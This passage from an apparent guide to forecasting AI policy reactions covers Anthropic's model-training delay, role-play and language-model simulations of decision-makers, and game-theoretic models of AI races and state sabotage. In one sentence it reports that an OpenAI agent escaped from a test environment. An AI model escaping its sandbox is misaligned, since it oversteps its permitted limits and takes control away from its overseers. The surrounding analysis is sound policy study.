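Amodei made two further commitments on the same day. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. This commitment has a date, but its trigger is the company's own satisfaction. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit. The 14-day window is exact, which is rare in commitments of this kind, though only insiders could see a breach. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the industry to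 wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

OpenAI published its own statement later that day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and that nobody pass a limit without proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that did not. Because the first limit is unspecified, the proposal does not yet have the trigger that an if-then commitment needs.

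A forecaster using OpenAI's competitor clause would not have predicted the statement, because the clause covers a careless rival, not one that slows down. It is also doubtful that the statement was a reaction to Anthropic. Lotz calls the statement a separate essay that echoed Amodei's concerns. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the idea the week before, and Altman had called for shared standards at the United Nations in September, so the baseline rate of such statements was already high.

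A matching delay would be a much clearer reaction, and a forecaster can still write a claim about one. The trigger was Anthropic's announcement on 30 November, and the response would be an announcement by OpenAI, by 30 December, that it is delaying the training or release of a model for safety reasons. The probability should be low. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, but only after one of its own AI agents escaped from a test environment. It also argues that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones are not left behind, which suggests it does not want to slow down alone.

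Amodei believes that rivals react to good examples. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that once a few recruits have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become "much more interested" in the practice. This is a reaction function with a probability close to 100%, but outsiders can't observe the conversations or the interest. A testable version would name a practice and give rivals a deadline for adopting it.

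### Broken promises or honest ones

People disagree about what the February 2026 rewrite implies for Anthropic's other commitments. On one reading, the company broke its word. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is against its interests, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it ever had to pause. Its stated reason, that competitors might carry on regardless, was just as foreseeable in 2023. If this reading is right, forecasters should lower their estimate of the chance that any of Anthropic's rules will still be in force once following it becomes burdensome.

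The other reading is that Anthropic admitted it would not have followed the old rule. GovAI leans this way, and on balance prefers a company that admits its limits to one that keeps rules on paper and ignores them. If so, the new policy would be more reliable for forecasters than the old one, because it promises less and Anthropic is more likely to do what it still promises. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, a reaction that would also be worth forecasting.

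The record since February partly supports both sides. In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, ruling out cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing. The change looks like an attempt to avoid meeting the threshold, but four months later the company announced that it had met it anyway. The November delay went beyond what the policy required, which a company that only wanted to shed constraints would be unlikely to do. But it is unclear what the delay cost Anthropic, since its shares rose by 15.9% that day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that are not obvious. If he is right, even a kept promise is weak evidence that the company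 acted because of the promise.

The two readings lead to different predictions about Appendix A. If Anthropic tends to abandon promises that are about to become a burden, we should expect it to weaken the first scenario shortly before it has both a highly capable model and a clear lead. If it has kept only the promises it means to honour, we should expect it to leave the wording unchanged and, once it has that model and lead, either delay or publish its argument that the risk is contained.

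## Acting out the response: role-play and simulated actors

Another way to predict a response is to have people act it out. The forecaster casts some of them as the actor and others as the parties it must deal with, tells them that the trigger has occurred, and records what they decide. This suits responses that emerge from an argument between two sides, because one person thinking alone finds it hard to work out how each side would reply to the other.

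### How to run a session

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, described the procedure in *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001). In the example of the invented AI agency, set on the day after AI agents disable a hospital's computers, the forecaster writes role sheets for the agency's director and a board member, and for the company's chief executive and its lawyer. Each sheet describes that person's goals and powers. Everyone also gets the same page describing the incident, the history between the two sides and the agency's options: a statement, an investigation, a proposed rule or a suspension.

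The players read their role sheets before the page about the incident, because the order matters. Armstrong cites an experiment in which pairs negotiating a law case reached different results depending on whether they read their roles or the case description first. In his own sessions, each side prepared for 20 minutes and then met the other at a conference table until they agreed or ran out of time. Each player then separately wrote down the decision or, if the sides had not reached one, what they thought it would have been.

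The forecaster then repeats the session with new players. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half of them with a different description of the situation, and more if the results vary a lot. The forecaster uses the share of sessions that end in a decision as its probability, so four strikes in five sessions mean an 80% chance of a strike.

Ten sessions give only a rough estimate of how likely a response is. Suppose two of them end with the agency suspending the model, an outcome the forecaster had given a 3% chance. The formula used for the log of chip controls gives 3/12, or 25%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 52%. That interval is too narrow, because all ten groups worked from similar role sheets. If the sheets don't mention that a court could overturn a suspension within days, the players will order too many suspensions, and a hundred more sessions with the same sheets would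 not correct the error. Still, the gap between 3% and 25% is a good reason to check both the sheets and the earlier estimate.

The sessions also give a response rate but no baseline for how often players would have acted without the incident. The forecaster could estimate one by running a few sessions with the incident deleted from the page, then subtract it from the response rate. But players who have come to a simulated meeting may feel they ought to decide something even without an incident.

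### Game theorists against students

Kesten Green, who questioned the CIA's figures for Bueno de Mesquita's model, has done the most to test role-play against other methods. Green's 2002 study used disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, each with a list of possible decisions. Some participants read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely, while others acted the conflict out. Both groups were mostly students. Green also emailed 558 game theorists. The 21 who sent usable forecasts spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

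The role-players reached the real decision in 64% of 158 sessions. The game theorists were right in 37% of 99 forecasts and the unaided judges in 28% of 207, while picking at random would have been right 27% of the time. (These are averages across the six conflicts.)

In one of the six, the players sat as the board of the drug company Upjohn and never met the other side. Regulators had recommended taking Upjohn's drug Panalba off the market. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do themselves, only 2% said they would keep selling the drug and fight the ban. But of 83 groups who played the board, in 12 countries, none withdrew the drug and 76% decided to keep selling it and fight, as Upjohn did. To predict how an AI company would react to evidence that its product is dangerous, it is therefore better to ask people to act as its board than to ask them what they think is right.

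The game theorists did even better on Panalba, at 84%. Green dropped it from the second study because it involved no interaction, and added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had said their methods could handle. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives these percentages of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
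|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker asks a supermarket chain to sell its goods | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telecoms company tries to buy a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steel company's managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
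| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Few people expect this. Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including business academics and conflict managers, to guess the results. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

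The role-players' most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts. In those seven, it came up in 67% of sessions on average. If such shares were accurate probabilities, the most common decision would be right about two thirds of the time. It was right somewhat more often than that, but eight conflicts are too few to tell whether forecasters should adjust the shares upwards.

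Acting out a conflict predicted decisions better than thinking about the roles. In *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduates and 103 second-year students tried to predict decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about how each party would see the situation. The naval postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%, against 28% for chance. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones. The benefit seems to come from the interaction between role-players, so a forecaster who only imagines being the minister probably won't get it.

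The best of the cheaper methods was structured analogies. An expert lists past conflicts that resemble the current one, rates how similar each is, and matches each outcome to one of the possible decisions in the current conflict. Someone else then uses a fixed rule to turn these ratings into a forecast, which keeps the expert from choosing an answer first and then finding analogies to fit it. The doctoral thesis *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003) found that experts who used this method alone were right in 45% of 60 forecasts, compared with about a third for experts who used no formal method. For the AI agency, an expert might list a food regulator's response to a poisoning outbreak and an aviation regulator's response to a crash.

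### Reasons for doubt

In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002), Armstrong concluded that most of the possible biases in the comparison favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, expected to see their names in print and wanted their subject to do well. Many role-players were students taking part in class, and some may not have taken the exercise seriously. After leaving out Panalba, Armstrong also left out each of the other conflicts in turn and found that role-play still made 42 to 54% fewer errors than the game theorists.

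The choice of conflicts is a bigger worry. Armstrong himself warned that researchers may pick past cases because the outcome was surprising, which makes unaided judgement look bad. The results for the first three conflicts in the table, which he chose in the 1980s, are consistent with this. Unaided judges were right only 11% of the time on them, far worse than chance, compared with 55% for role-players. On the five conflicts that Green added, unaided judges were right 43% of the time and role-players 66%. Role-play is still clearly more accurate on these, but by 23 percentage points instead of 44.

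Armstrong and Green also produced nearly all the evidence. Of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 study, 119 came from Armstrong's earlier work. With the editor's permission, Armstrong also told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if he dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns. The results may still be right, and Armstrong asked for a replication by someone who believes in game theory. Until independent researchers replicate the results, forecasters should expect role-play to have a smaller advantage than the published figures indicate.

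For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended. A real forecaster has to write the list beforehand and may leave out what actually happens. The American football case is more reassuring because the role-players acted it out before anyone knew how the dispute would end. They worked from a description based on press reports that predated the negotiations. Six of the ten role-plays ended in a strike, and on 8 July 1982 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published Armstrong's prediction that there would be one. At the time, an insurer was selling cover that assumed a strike was much less likely. The players went on strike for most of the regular season.

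Role-play also seems to lose its advantage when many parties are involved. From 1908 to 1984, students at Washington and Lee University staged mock party conventions and correctly predicted 13 of 18 presidential candidates. But in the 12 cases where there were also opinion polls, the conventions and the polls were each right 8 times. A forecaster might therefore role-play a meeting between a regulator and a company, but not a vote in Congress.

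Time is less of an obstacle. Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts take about 50 hours of an expert's time, 40 of which are spent writing the description.

### What AI exercises record

People who work on AI policy already run role-plays, but mostly to educate the players and explore possible futures. In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and companies racing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games, almost 200 hours of play. Its findings come from a structured interview with the three senior facilitators about what they remembered.

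Several of these findings resemble reaction functions without numbers. Companies in the game generally stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments make policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. When one bloc is about to win the race, the losing side often uses military force to stop it from deploying its system. But "often" might mean 15 games or 35, and we can't tell which from recollections. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. This matters for any claim that uses the president's party as a state condition.

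The research organisation RAND runs a series of exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold for AGI and asks for government support. The participants discuss both events with a simulated National Security Advisor and recommend a course of action to the President.

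The report records what participants debated but not how many groups recommended each action. It does identify beliefs that changed the recommendations. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. A forecaster could use this by finding out, before any triggering event, which of these beliefs the President's advisers hold.

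Neither exercise was designed to produce scorable forecasts. The triggers may be years away or may never occur, the players can respond however they like, and nobody sets a deadline. An organiser could fix this with little extra work by adding one round about an event that might happen within the year. Each group would choose from a list of responses, and the organiser would publish the counts. Six groups would be too few to estimate a probability precisely, but enough to start a track record.

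### Language models in the roles

Researchers have begun to cast language models as central bankers, companies and heads of government, and can run the same session hundreds of times at little cost. Convincing dialogue doesn't show that a simulation is accurate, though. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies of simulated people, 15 of which checked only whether the results seemed plausible.

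The most impressive score comes from *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which simulated the committee that sets US interest rates. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o played an analyst, an economist and three types of committee member. The analyst worked out what financial markets expected, the economist drafted three options, and the members debated them and voted. Each of the 16 scheduled meetings from February 2023 to December 2024 was simulated five times. The best version correctly predicted 15 of the 16 decisions (93.75%), compared with nine for always predicting "no change".

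The score is less impressive given the information the agents had. Their inputs included market odds for each decision from shortly before the meeting, and picking the decision with the highest odds might have scored as well. Hou and colleagues compare their system with other models but not with those odds. GPT-4o's training data also probably covered some of the meetings. It certainly covered those in 2018, when the system got all eight right.

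Le and colleagues tested simulated actors on AI policy. They collected 1,260 AI policies and asked models which groups, such as chipmakers or leading AI labs, each policy would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. For 153 policies from 2024 onwards, they compared the answers with what another model had extracted from published expert analyses. In one version, a separate agent played each group, while in another a single prompt covered all the groups.

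The single prompt did better with all three models, scoring 0.07 to 0.12 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 for telling help from harm. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02, and longer conversations brought no consistent gain. In three simulated debates about the 2022 US chip controls, no actor changed its position in ten rounds, even when the written summaries described such changes.

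This is the opposite of what Green found with people, who predicted well only when they interacted. The tasks differ, since Le and colleagues asked who would gain or lose and Green asked what the parties would decide. Le and colleagues also used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. But there is other evidence that interaction is hard for models. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that they predict poorly when several actors' moves affect each other. Perhaps a model playing both sides lacks the pride and impatience of human players.

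Comparisons with human players are not encouraging either. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as student teams in four crisis simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Each question had three to six options, so random choices would have matched 17 to 33% of the time. The study also did not compare the models with real governments, since the students were only standing in for them.

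### How simulated actors mislead

A model that already knows what happened can appear to predict it. Researchers often try to prevent this by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models with more than 470 forecasting questions, some of which had resolved before the models' training data ended and some after. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. In politics and geopolitics, the areas most relevant to predicting what governments will do, it removed only 33%.

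Li and colleagues also ruled out that the later questions were harder. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, did worse, at 0.204. The two were about equally accurate on questions that neither could have seen. Researchers can't detect the problem by reading a model's reasoning, because nearly all of it looked as if the model had followed the instruction. The only safe test is to use triggers that occur after the training data ends.

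*Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) describes a test in which language models played market participants reacting to European Central Bank press conferences, all held after the training data ended. In one case, the simulated participants recognised that the bank's message was ambiguous but did not reproduce the wide range of real opinions about a conflict and its effects.

Too little disagreement between runs is a serious fault in a method that estimates probabilities from the spread of results. In the Federal Reserve simulation, 93% of votes matched the same agent's most common vote across the five runs. Hou and colleagues count this stability as a strength, which it may be for a committee that signals its decisions in advance, but for a less predictable actor it leads to overconfident forecasts. Suppose a model gives the same answer however many times it is run, and such answers are right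 60% of the time. A forecaster who treats this agreement as 100% certainty will have an average Brier score of 0.40, while one who says 60% will score 0.24.

Models can also be biased towards or against escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. None of them chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure. Yet in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models given geopolitical scenarios in English chose the option "escalate" only once in more than 700 decisions, and usually preferred to negotiate or to match the other side. Since the bias can go either way, a forecaster cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

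Small changes in wording can affect the results as much as the choice of model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. When Le and colleagues let simulated actors form coalitions over chip controls, none of the 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese members. When they instructed the actors to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions included both.

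Listing an option makes a model more likely to choose it. Le and colleagues replayed 121 cases in which an agent had accepted another agent's proposal. Without the proposal, the agent took the proposed action 5.8% of the time. It did so 35.5% of the time when given the full argument for the action, and 40.5% of the time when the prompt only named the action as available. Including "suspend the model" on the AI agency's list may therefore create much of the probability that the simulation reports for that action. It would help to run the simulation both with and without the list, and to vary the wording and the model. Runs without a list are also an easy way to find decisions that the forecaster forgot to include, before involving human players.

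## Comparison with game-theoretic models

A game-theoretic model calculates what role-players work out by arguing. The forecaster lists the actors (the players), the actions each could take, and what each would gain or lose from every combination of actions (the payoffs). The model then shows which actions are consistent with each other.

Reaction functions written separately for each actor may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster claims that if Anthropic delays a model, there is a 90% chance that OpenAI keeps to its own schedule, and that if OpenAI does so, there is an 80% chance that Anthropic cuts its delay short. (The numbers are invented, like the payoffs below.) Each claim looks sensible alone, but Anthropic can foresee both steps, and a company that expects to abandon a delay has little reason to announce one. Either Anthropic gains something from even a short delay,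 or one of the numbers is wrong. Building a game exposes such conflicts because each player chooses with the others' likely choices in mind.

### Equilibrium and the first move

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no player can gain by changing only its own. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative action a_i,

u_i(a_i\*, a_−i\*) ≥ u_i(a_i, a_−i\*)

where u_i is the player's payoff, a_i\* is its equilibrium action and a_−i\* stands for everyone else's. Cournot's two spring owners are at a Nash equilibrium when they sell 4 units each, because 4 is the best response to 4.

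Those owners choose at the same time. In a leader-follower game, which economists also call a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. If R(a) is the follower's best response to a, the leader picks the action that maximises

u_L(a, R(a))

The leader therefore needs to know the follower's reaction function before deciding how much to sell. If one spring owner commits to selling q units, the other will sell (12 − q)/2. The price is then 6 − q/2, and the leader earns q(6 − q/2), which is highest when q is 6. The follower then sells 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9, compared with 16 each when they choose at the same time. A forecaster who gets the order of moves wrong will mispredict both owners, even with perfect knowledge of the market.

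### Matching a rival's release

Suppose a rival releases a model, and a company has one of its own nearly ready. Matching the release now would gain the company 10, but with probability p the model causes an accident that costs 100. Delaying for more tests removes the risk and gains 4. The company matches if

10 − 100p > 4

which means that p is below 6%. If its customers are loyal and delay is worth 8, the limit falls to 2%.

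This is a reaction function with a trigger, a response and a state condition, but outsiders cannot observe p or the value of delay. If p is 4%, the company matches in the first case and delays in the second. A forecaster who misjudges customer loyalty will confidently predict the wrong response.

The forecaster can assign probabilities to what only the company knows. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10%, the chance of a match is 60% when delay is worth 4 and 20% when it is worth 8. If those two values are equally likely, the forecast is 40%. This forecast is usable, but it comes almost entirely from the forecaster's guesses about the company rather than from the game.

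Forecasts about states have the same weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyses when two countries would keep an agreement not to race. It assumes that winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. A country would then cheat only if it thought it had at least a 74% chance of winning. This threshold matches a simple rule in which a country cheats when the chance of winning × 1.5 × 0.9 exceeds 1. But according to the same analysis, winning could be worth 2 to 10 times as much as cooperating to a state that values resources in proportion to their quantity. Under the simple rule, the threshold would be 56% if winning were worth 2 times as much and 11% if it were worth 10 times as much, and nobody can directly observe which kind of state China or the United States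 is.

### What the payoffs leave open

Even a forecaster who knew every payoff could be stuck. Suppose two companies each have a model ready and neither has released it. Waiting is worth 8 to a company if the other waits too, and 4 if the other releases. With p at 4%, releasing is worth 6 either way:

| | Rival releases | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases | 6 | 6 |
| Company waits | 4 | 8 |

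Each company will do what it expects the other to do, so both releasing and both waiting are Nash equilibria. The payoffs don't determine which one will occur, although both companies would prefer the one in which both wait. The game has a single equilibrium only below 2% or above 6%.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a more realistic model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. A firm that goes beyond that level exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. To predict which will occur in that middle range, a forecaster needs information from outside the model, such as the firms' history or a public promise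 that both believe.

Behaviour also reveals less about payoffs than one might hope. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. Acceleration by either imposes a cost c on both, because it makes the AGI more dangerous. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from 50% to x. Accelerating against a country that does not accelerate therefore pays when

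(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so that the left side is 16. If c is 10, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But in both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. An observer who sees both racing therefore cannot tell which game they are in, or whether they would keep to a verified slowdown if offered one. Both would keep to it if c is 20 but would want to cheat if c is 10.

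Threats are harder to test from a log. If a threat works, nobody takes the action it was meant to deter, and the threatened response never happens. The log looks the same if the threat was empty but nobody wanted to take that action anyway.

### When better actions are only more likely

Players in experiments often depart from Nash equilibrium without acting at random. In the 1990s the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed that people choose better actions more often but do not always choose the best one. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) calls this approach, known as quantal response, a popular model for analysing experiments. In its most common form, the probability of action a is

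P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b))

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, the sum runs over all the available actions b, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. When λ is 0, every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the player gets closer to always choosing the best response.

In the release example with p at 4%, matching is worth 2 more than delaying if delay is worth 4. With λ at 0.5, the company then matches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If delay is worth 8, the probability is 27%. Misjudging the customers now hurts a forecaster's score less, because a forecaster who said 73% and was wrong gets a Brier score of 0.53, while one who predicted a match with certainty gets 1.

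When players react to each other, their probabilities have to agree. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's probabilities are its quantal response to the others' probabilities. Take the two companies with models ready, and let r be the probability that each releases. Waiting is worth 8 − 4r on average. If p is 3%, releasing is worth 7, and r has to satisfy

r = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5(4r − 1)))

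The only solution is about 72%. Nash equilibrium allowed both companies to release or both to wait, but with this much noise there is a single forecast that someone can score. (If λ is high enough, several solutions return.)

The forecaster must fix λ before the trigger, ideally by estimating it from earlier decisions. Otherwise, they could choose a λ afterwards that makes almost any account of the payoffs fit. If releasing is the better action, for example, every release rate between 50% and 100% fits some value of λ. Formal tests rest on further assumptions. The test in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) also assumes that players are risk-neutral and that all the data come from one equilibrium, so a failed test may only mean that one of those assumptions was wrong.

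Real choices can be very noisy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing everything, depending on the group. In a simplified version of the game, the equilibrium strategy at 60% starts with Unsafe, while at 90% it starts with Safe and then copies the opponent. The 338 participants chose Unsafe about as often at 90% as at 60%. The researchers fitted a model in which players copy more successful strategies by the same formula, and the best fit had a sensitivity of 0.01. At that sensitivity, a player comparing two strategies would switch to the better one only 73% of the time, even if it earned 100 points more, which is as much as the whole prize.

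*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same race with language models and found that the models' policies were more extreme than people's, so estimating λ from simulated players, though convenient, may give the wrong value for people.

### Developers who trade safety for speed

Many models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the J. Scott Armstrong who studied role-play.) In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

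Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. At the equilibrium these balance:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, it is 67%.

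The implied prediction is that developers spend less on safety when a new competitor enters or an existing one draws level. In a scorable version, the trigger would be a rival overtaking a company on a named index of model performance. The predicted response would be that the company releases a model within 90 days and gives outside safety testers less time with it than they had with its predecessor. It would count against the claim if companies did this no more often after such triggers than in other 90-day periods. Scoring the prediction would depend on companies publishing the testing times, and a forecaster should expect gaps in that data.

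The experiment offers some support. Among participants who had just played Safe and were level with their opponent, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that they chose Unsafe next. However, this result came from an exploratory analysis, after both preregistered hypotheses had failed.

Race models can disagree even about the direction of a response, so a forecaster who reads only one may not realize that the prediction depends on the choice of model. Suppose a new law makes companies disclose what their unreleased AI models can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such information usually makes the race more dangerous, at least when enmity is high. In Fudenberg and Koh's, secrecy makes it more dangerous, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. One likely reason is that Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to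 each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms adjust continuously. Real companies also adjust, so the second model seems the better guide here.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. (Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, of the group decision model, is a different person.) Above a certain number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. If that is right, an executive's sincere fear of AGI is no evidence that the company will slow down.

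*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed of these models. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs cross this period in 18 months, and a rule binding all of them would lengthen it to 69 months. The 18 months is an input, taken from another group's scenario. Gan then sets the strength of the contest for commercial leadership so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the risk from each month, by 0.083. That would cut a 75% chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. If the labs hurried only because they were impatient and ignored the danger they impose on each other, a drop of 0.0075 would be enough to make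 them accept the delay. Gan attributes the difference to the contest, and so infers the labs' motive from behavior that is itself assumed.

Gan also predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will not slow the race. Six AI and chip companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. A slowdown by signatories would count against the model if their own documents showed that the audits were the reason. Anthropic's six-week delay two months after the signing is at best weak evidence against the model, because Amodei called for slowing down before the accord existed.

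That delay shows how hard it can be to tell the models apart. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way when one lab restrains itself, and how they respond depends on how the prize is divided. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader may pause while a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. If OpenAI announces no delay, it may be racing regardless of what its rivals do, or it may be a laggard in an industry that is pacing itself. To tell the difference, a forecaster would have to know who is ahead, and companies partly conceal that. The support that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced for Amodei's September proposal doesn't help, since a company gives up almost nothing by voicing support in any of these models.

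Critics can fairly object that the race is built into the assumptions. Abraham and colleagues concede that a lagging country may benefit from the leader's work, and if that benefit is large enough, waiting could be the better strategy. *To regulate or not* (2019) explains that it used a model because there was not yet enough data. Seven years later, there is more data on releases but still little on how much safety work companies skip.

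### Sabotage as a response to a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to states. It argues that if one state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals will sabotage the project, and that a state that foresees this will not make the bid. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

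This is a leader-follower game. Let G be what the bidding state gains if the bid succeeds, L what it loses if rivals sabotage the project, and q the probability that they do. The bid pays if

(1 − q)G > qL, or q < G/(G + L)

If L equals G, a 50% chance of sabotage is enough to deter. If the risk of war from sabotage makes L four times G, a 20% chance is enough.

The trigger that Hendrycks and colleagues stress most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. The response could start with covert sabotage and escalate through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. One prediction about the United States might be that if the Director of National Intelligence publicly states that a Chinese developer has begun fully autonomous AI research, then within 180 days either the President will publicly threaten the project or Reuters and the Associated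 Press will both report that the United States has attacked it. If the argument implies an 80% chance of this response after the statement and a sceptic puts it at 10%, a statement followed by neither outcome would favour the sceptic by 4.5 to 1 (90% against 20%).

A prediction that seems to have failed may still have been right, though, because covert sabotage can look like a technical fault and governments can make threats in private. It can be just as unclear whether the trigger has occurred. Anthropic's November announcement about its own threshold was based on models it had not yet built. The prediction's author should decide now whether a similar announcement from a Chinese company would count as the trigger.

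Hendrycks would probably object to such exact wording. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that deterrence does not require precise red lines. They note that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. They may be right about deterrence, but the example does not show that the threat worked, since perhaps nobody able to attack the grid wanted to. Ambiguity about red lines may keep a rival cautious, but it also makes the theory's predictions too vague to refute.

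*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) offers precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These cases show that states sabotage weapons programmes, but not how often. A log with a proper inclusion rule would also contain the Soviet bomb of 1949 and the Chinese bomb of 1964, neither of which the United States prevented. The Soviet Union of 1949 and the China of 1964 look more like today's China, as rivals, than Iran does.

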